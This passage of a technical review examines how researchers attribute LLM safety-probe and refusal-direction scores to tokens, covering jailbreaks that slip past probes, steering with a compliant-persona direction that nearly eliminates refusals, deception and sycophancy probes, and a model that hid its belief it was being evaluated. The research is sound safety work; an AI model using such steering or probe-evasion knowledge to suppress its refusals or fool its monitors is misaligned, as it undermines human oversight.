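whatever the other inputs are. Integrated gradients gives this result because the gradient is *w* everywhere, so averaging it along a path makes no difference. SHAP averages the effect of input *j* over many subsets of the other inputs, but the effect is the same in every subset. Gradient × input, measured from the same baseline, gives the formula directly. In the toy model with *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), an activation of (2, 1, 5) and a baseline of (0, 0, 1), all three methods give 1.2, 0.8 and 0.

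Perfect agreement between them is therefore only a check on the software, not evidence about the model. The identity covers only the step from the activation or its SAE features to the probe's score. Tracing the score back to tokens involves the rest of the network, which isn't linear, so the methods can differ there. They may still share mistakes. For example, both versions of LRP miss the effects of normalisation.

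The formula also explains why the averaged attributions in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study failed to predict the direction of an intervention's effect (a correlation of −0.05), while the probe's raw weights did better (0.41). Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP value over 2,000 sentences and used the average of 100 other sentences as the baseline. For the linear probe, this gives *wⱼ* times the difference between two averages from the same dataset, and that difference is mostly sampling noise. If a feature with a positive weight averages 1.02 in the main sample, its attribution is positive when the baseline average is 1.00 and negative when it is 1.04. Attributions for individual sentences avoid this problem, but among active features they still correlated only weakly with the signed effect (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one).

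### What checks have safety maps had?

Pan and colleagues judged their layer-14 heatmaps by eye, on one handcrafted prompt. They call partial LRP more faithful than the logit lens, but they don't report deleting the highlighted words to see how the score changes, and they show no maps for random directions. They did remove the cheerful-opening direction, which tested whether the model uses that direction but didn't check whether the map had found the right words.

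Their rewording experiment did test another set of tokens, traced from the largest components in the final layers. Avoiding these tokens reduced refusals and moved scores on the largest component towards those of harmless prompts, which is evidence that wording affects the score. But the researchers chose among several rewordings based on the model's responses, and they didn't compare them with rewordings that avoided randomly chosen words. Avoiding the tokens identified from the training data also didn't consistently reduce refusals.

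Doda located the original harmful request in 279 of the jailbreaks that the final-token probes missed, and in every case the probe flagged the request. This isn't conclusive, because the same probes also flagged at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt. Another stretch of the jailbreak of the same length might also have scored high, and comparing the two would show whether the request was responsible.

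Other studies used stronger controls, though not always for tokens. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which studied Gemma's response to a question about hugging, found that its top features affected the refusal score more than randomly chosen ones did. It added up gradients over the whole prompt, so the comparison doesn't test the contribution of any one word.

| Explanation | How the researchers checked it | Comparison |
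|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: layer-14 heatmaps | By eye, on one prompt | None reported |
| Pan and colleagues: tokens traced from the final layers | Rewording prompts to avoid them | None reported |
| Doda: score at each token | Locating the harmful request | Harmless prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues: harm words | Adding a word to the prompt | Neutral words and random directions |
| Yeo and colleagues: suffix words | Adding the suffix token by token | Random features, but only for the harm features |
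| *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*: SAE features | Adding the feature to the activations | Random features |

Yeo and colleagues' experiment is the most like a deletion curve, but it runs in reverse and follows the order of the text instead of the order of relevance. Zhang and colleagues have the best controls, but their experiment doesn't test a map because they chose the words in advance.

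### A minimal protocol

A basic test of one direction on one prompt takes little compute. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used a fast approximation to shortlist attention heads involved in refusal, then measured each head's effect by activation patching. LRP can similarly shortlist tokens, such as the three most relevant, whose effects can then be measured by rerunning the model.

1. Replace the three tokens with neutral words that fit the sentence, and record how far the score falls. Then do the same for 200 random sets of three tokens from the same prompt, matched for type of word and for position, since relevance may favour some positions. If only six random sets lower the score as much, the chance of a result this good from arbitrary tokens is about 3 per cent.

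2. Measure the effect of the same replacements on random directions, dividing each change by how much scores on that direction normally vary between prompts. Trace some random directions back to tokens as well. If their maps highlight the same three words, those words probably matter to the activation in general and not to this direction in particular. To test behaviour, add a random direction of equal length to the activations. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, this control produced no refusals.

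3. Write several natural paraphrases that keep the request but change its wording, preferably with the help of someone who hasn't seen the map. The score should fall if the direction responds to the wording, and stay about the same if it responds to the request.

4. Do the reverse by keeping the wording and making the request harmless. The edited training prompts of Xue and colleagues, such as the one about opening a filing cabinet legally, are a good model for this.

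The last two steps give four kinds of prompt. With made-up scores for a direction that supposedly detects hypothetical framing, the results might be:

| | Hypothetical framing | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmless request | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Here the framing adds about 4 to the score whether or not the request is harmful, and the harm adds at most 0.5, so the label fits. If the harmless request in a hypothetical framing had scored only 2.1, the direction would be responding to the combination of framing and harm. A heatmap of the original prompt could look the same in both cases.

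## Does a list of tokens tell us what the direction stands for?

A token map can pass every test of faithfulness without showing what the direction detects, because it covers only the prompts that someone traced. Suppose a direction's top tokens are "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". The direction might detect those words, any request set in an unreal situation, or long prompts in a literary style. If the jailbreaks in the dataset are all long stories that begin with "Imagine", all three could produce the same list. One could tell them apart by testing the direction on "What would happen if...", which describes an unreal situation without using any of the words, and on "This is not a hypothetical question", which uses one of the words without describing an unreal situation.

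Joad and colleagues ran into this problem with SAE features. They used a language model to describe features that were active in several kinds of refusal. Some of these features got descriptions about harm on prompts from SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, but about the model's abilities on prompts from CoCoNot, which includes requests that a model can't carry out.

### Words or context

If a direction detects vocabulary, its token maps should highlight the words most typical of its category. Popovič and Färber (2026) tested this in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, using probes that recognise how two names are related, for example that a bridge crosses a river. Their method would also work for safety probes. The researchers trained probes on five examples of each of 16 relations, in four models with one to eight billion parameters. They divided each probe's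 score among the tokens that the attention heads had read, and used the training examples to calculate how characteristic each word was of each relation.

The two sets of numbers were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.095 to 0.115, depending on the model. About half of the positive contributions did fall on words characteristic of the predicted relation, but only 5 to 8 per cent of the probes' errors were consistent with a strong reliance on typical vocabulary. Popovič and Färber conclude that vocabulary contributes to the probes' decisions but doesn't drive most of them.

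That conclusion may overrate the probes. Five examples give a noisy estimate of which words are characteristic, and noise lowers any correlation. The figure of one half is hard to interpret without knowing what share of a prompt's words count as characteristic. Looking at errors also misses shortcuts that usually give the right answer. A probe that relied on the word "bridge" to predict "crosses" would usually be right, and the probes were in fact more precise for relations whose examples shared more vocabulary.

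A cleaner test keeps the words the same and changes only the context. Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true statements, such as one about the reclassification of Pluto, and removed the last five words of each. They presented each shortened statement as the assistant's reply after an instruction that described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. They applied their probes only to the reply, so any difference in score came from the instruction. Identical words got different scores, and three of the five probe designs perfectly separated held-out honest and deceptive cases. A list of these probes' top tokens would contain the same words for both cases.

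Tracing the score back through attention might lead to the word "deceptive" in the instruction, in which case the probe would be detecting that word. Another of Bajwa and Poesio's tests makes this less likely. It has 27 scenarios in which the reply is again identical in both versions, but the instruction describes a situation that makes it honest or deceptive. In one scenario, the assistant tells a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is true in one version and false in the other. Four of the five probes ranked deceptive replies above honest ones at least about 96 per cent of the time.

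The probes did much worse when the lie was in the wording of the reply. In 371 roleplay scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive answer, the best probe scored 0.706, where 0.5 is chance. Bajwa and Poesio suggest these scenarios are further from the training data, and note that a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.964.

The probe may also have learned to detect a motive to deceive. In the T-shirt example, only the deceptive version of the instruction offers the assistant a reward for making the sale. A probe that detected such a motive would do well on that test but poorly on the roleplay scenarios, where the same incentive to lie precedes both the honest and deceptive answers.

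The probes for sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim) raise a similar doubt. A sycophantic reply repeats the user's claim, but so do 29 per cent of the counterexamples in the training data, because there the user was right. A probe that detected only repetition would rank a sycophantic reply above a counterexample 71 per cent of the time and tie in the other 29 per cent, for a score of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The best probe scored 0.976 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, so it must have detected more than repetition there. On arithmetic, the best score was 0.879, barely above what repetition alone would give if the proportions are the same. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut. A token map wouldn't reveal it either, since it could highlight the repeated answer whether or not the probe relied on the shortcut.

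### One component, two features

Another problem is that the components Pan and colleagues traced with partial LRP are singular vectors, which are always at right angles to one another, while the features a model uses don't have to be.

Suppose roleplay moves an activation along *a* = (1, 0) and a fictional setting moves it along *b* = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these directions is 0.6, so they are 53 degrees apart. Suppose also that training taught the model to make one change in proportion to the score on *a*, and a second change, equally strong and at right angles to the first, in proportion to the score on *b*. A singular value decomposition of the total change can't return *a* and *b*, because they aren't perpendicular. It returns their sum and their difference, each scaled to length 1:

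*v*₁ = (0.89, 0.45) and *v*₂ = (0.45, −0.89)

| Activation moves along | Score on *v*₁ | Score on *v*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (roleplay) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| *b* (fictional setting) | 0.89 | −0.45 |

The first component responds equally to both features, and the second distinguishes between them. Token lists from partial LRP would hide this difference. The method starts from the squared score, so when a prompt contains only one of the features, the words that activate it have positive relevance for both components. Both lists would then mix roleplay words with fiction words, and a reader might conclude that the model has two detectors for the same thing.

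The result is better if one change is much stronger than the other. If the response to roleplay were much stronger, *v*₁ would lie almost exactly along *a*, and *v*₂ would be close to (0, 1), the part of *b* that *a* doesn't share. But a fictional setting would still score 0.6 on *v*₁, the supposed roleplay component.

Pan and colleagues object that a probe's single vector may combine several features. Their own components may do the same, because they have to be perpendicular to each other. L14-C6, which mixes cheerful openings with imagined settings, may be an example. SAE features don't have to be perpendicular, so they avoid this particular problem.

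### How many refusal directions?

Directions for different kinds of refusal are usually partly aligned. Joad and colleagues computed a difference of means for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for categories about missing information or abilities.

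*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a gradient-based search that found several independent refusal directions, as well as "concept cones". A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the basic directions, then (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) are both in the cone, as are infinitely many others. When a whole cone controls refusal, a token list for one direction describes only one arbitrary member of that cone.

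The same paper shows that perpendicular directions can still interact. Changing the score on one doesn't immediately change the score on the other, but later layers are nonlinear and can combine the two. Two separate token lists therefore don't establish that the model has two separate mechanisms.

There is also a good case for a single axis. Arditi and colleagues described their direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal because removing it largely ended refusals and adding it caused them. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma, each one made the model refuse 92 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of harmless ones. Differences are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off at lower strengths. The directions did differ in the wording they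 produced. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it say briefly that it was confused, and the safety directions made it mention harm or illegality.

Geometry explains part of this result. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 10 units along one also adds 5 units along the other, but removing one leaves 87 per cent of the other's length. Adding a direction should therefore hide the differences between kinds of refusal more than removing it does. This fits Joad and colleagues' results, in which the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of prompts in the non-safety categories after they removed the safety direction.

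They also computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories. Removing it ended 70 to 87 per cent of refusals in three models, while removing a single-category direction usually had a much smaller effect on the same prompts. This suggests that the category directions share a large component. Directions can share such a component and still be distinct. For 11 directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5, the average direction has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them, so about 55 per cent of each direction's squared length lies along the average. A shared component could also explain why Shah and colleagues found near-identical token lists for weapons and data theft.

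The common axis may be enough to predict whether the model will refuse. The reason for the refusal is more likely to show up in what the directions don't share, so a list of tokens dominated by the common axis would not show it.

### Harm, refusal and persona

Detecting harm and refusing seem to be separate steps. Reblitz-Richardson computed a harm direction at the end of the user's instruction in the open model GPT-OSS. Harmful and harmless prompts had average scores about five standard deviations apart on this direction, but its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only 0.16.

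Scores on two such directions can still rise and fall together, as the two entries do in the activations (1, 1), (4, 4) and (8, 8). In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the refusal reading followed the harm reading across requests. Refusal readings were 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above those of ordinary harmless prompts for requests the model answered, and 6.3 to 8.3 above for requests it refused. If the same prompts score high on both directions, the two top-token lists may look alike even though the directions have different functions in the model.

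Early results from Anthropic suggest how the two parts might work together. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the prompt also said that the user intended harm. The researchers traced the drop to harm-detection features in the attention keys, which interacted with a refusal feature in the queries to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

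In this experiment, the model chose the wrong letter but never declined to answer. Someone who labelled the feature from its effect on these questions might not have thought of refusal. The effect depends on a query and a key together, so the tokens that activate either feature give only half of the explanation.

Later layers can also prevent a refusal signal from taking effect. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When they added it at layer 20, Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction isn't the refusal direction reversed, which would give a cosine of −1.

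Adding the refusal direction back at layer 14 barely changed Llama's refusal rate, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5 per cent. Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes a refusal in earlier layers and that the persona determines whether later layers express it.

In their most striking result, removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had added the direction at that same layer, so removing it largely undid the addition. Removing it at layer 18 had no such effect, as expected, since that layer comes before the addition. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because removing the persona direction there restored the rate to 85.9 per cent, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6 per cent.

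The persona also damaged the model's output, and 56 per cent of Llama's responses were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text. It isn't clear whether a persona set by an ordinary prompt would work the same way as a vector added to the activations. If it does, the same words could produce the same refusal score in two conversations but lead to a refusal in only one.

### Reading a direction and acting on it

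A direction that detects a property well may be a poor way to change the model's behaviour. Suppose the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by (4, 2), and within each group the two entries vary independently, with variances of 16 and 1. The best linear detector divides each entry of the difference by its variance, which gives (0.25, 2) and puts most of the weight on the less noisy second entry. Along this direction, the groups' average scores are 2.2 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.2 along the difference of means.

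The two directions are 56 degrees apart, so their token maps would differ. Suppose one word adds (1, 0) to the activation and another adds (0, 1). With both directions scaled to length 1, the first word contributes 0.89 to the difference-of-means score and 0.12 to the detector's score. The second contributes 0.45 to the difference-of-means score and 0.99 to the detector's, so the word that contributes most depends on which direction the researcher traces.

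Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. When λ is small, *w* is close to the best detector, and when λ is very large, it is close to the difference of means. The researchers tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. To make the steering comparison fair, they scaled each direction to have the same average effect on the model's predictions for neutral sentences.

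In every model, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it, and the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means. The best detectors ranked a random example of the concept above a random counterexample 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But the direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21 to 64 per cent of the difference of means' effect on the model's preference for true answers. In a sweep over layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best detection direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

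The loss in steering performance from using a detector varied. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means. Some directions between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering.

Sadeghi and Becker didn't test refusal, but they point out that the usual refusal direction is a difference of means, which puts it among the directions that tend to be better for steering. Many safety monitors use trained probes instead. Words traced from a monitor's probe may therefore be weak evidence of why the model refuses, even if experiments have shown that the refusal direction affects the model's behaviour.

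Bajwa and Poesio's results agree for two of three behaviours. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, gave the best detector for deception and for high-stakes conversations, while the difference of means steered better. For sycophancy, a difference of means at the last token detected best, and the direction from an attention probe steered best. Sycophancy may be an exception only because the researchers never tried steering with the last-token direction.

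The best layers for detection and steering also differed. Detection worked best at layer 20 for high-stakes conversations and layer 19 for sycophancy, but steering had its largest effect at layers 6 to 10 for both. A token list traced from the best detection layer would therefore explain a score computed about ten layers after those where steering had the most effect.

That study measured steering in two ways, by whether a direction changed the model's judgement of a transcript and by whether it changed the replies the model wrote. Adding the high-stakes direction to unfamiliar conversations strongly increased the model's tendency to judge them as high-stakes. But it hardly changed the replies, whose average urgency rating rose from 1.67 to at most 2.38 out of 10.

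To find out which words cause refusals, a researcher should trace a direction that changes refusals when added or removed, even if another direction detects harmful prompts more accurately. The layer also matters, since a direction that changes refusals at layer 10 may have little effect at layer 20.

### Descriptions instead of token lists

A list of tokens from the prompt can't express some of the properties in this section, such as "the assistant has a reason to lie" or "this request is fictional but the harm is real". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that describes activations in sentences. It uses two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct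 the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activation.

During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A token list might have highlighted the parts of the prompt that made the model suspicious, but someone would still have had to guess what those parts had in common. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, including changing the prompts. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied.

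The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. A description can help the second model reconstruct an activation and still mislead a human reader. For example, the two models could come to use a phrase in a way that people wouldn't expect. A description also covers a whole activation, while a safety direction is only one part of it. Researchers could study a direction by comparing the descriptions before and after changing the activation's score on it, but this wouldn't show which input tokens activated the direction.

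Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards research that could help safety work within about 18 months, partly out of concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. People investigating unwanted behaviour also often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decisions. A written description is better suited to the first question, and token attribution to the second.
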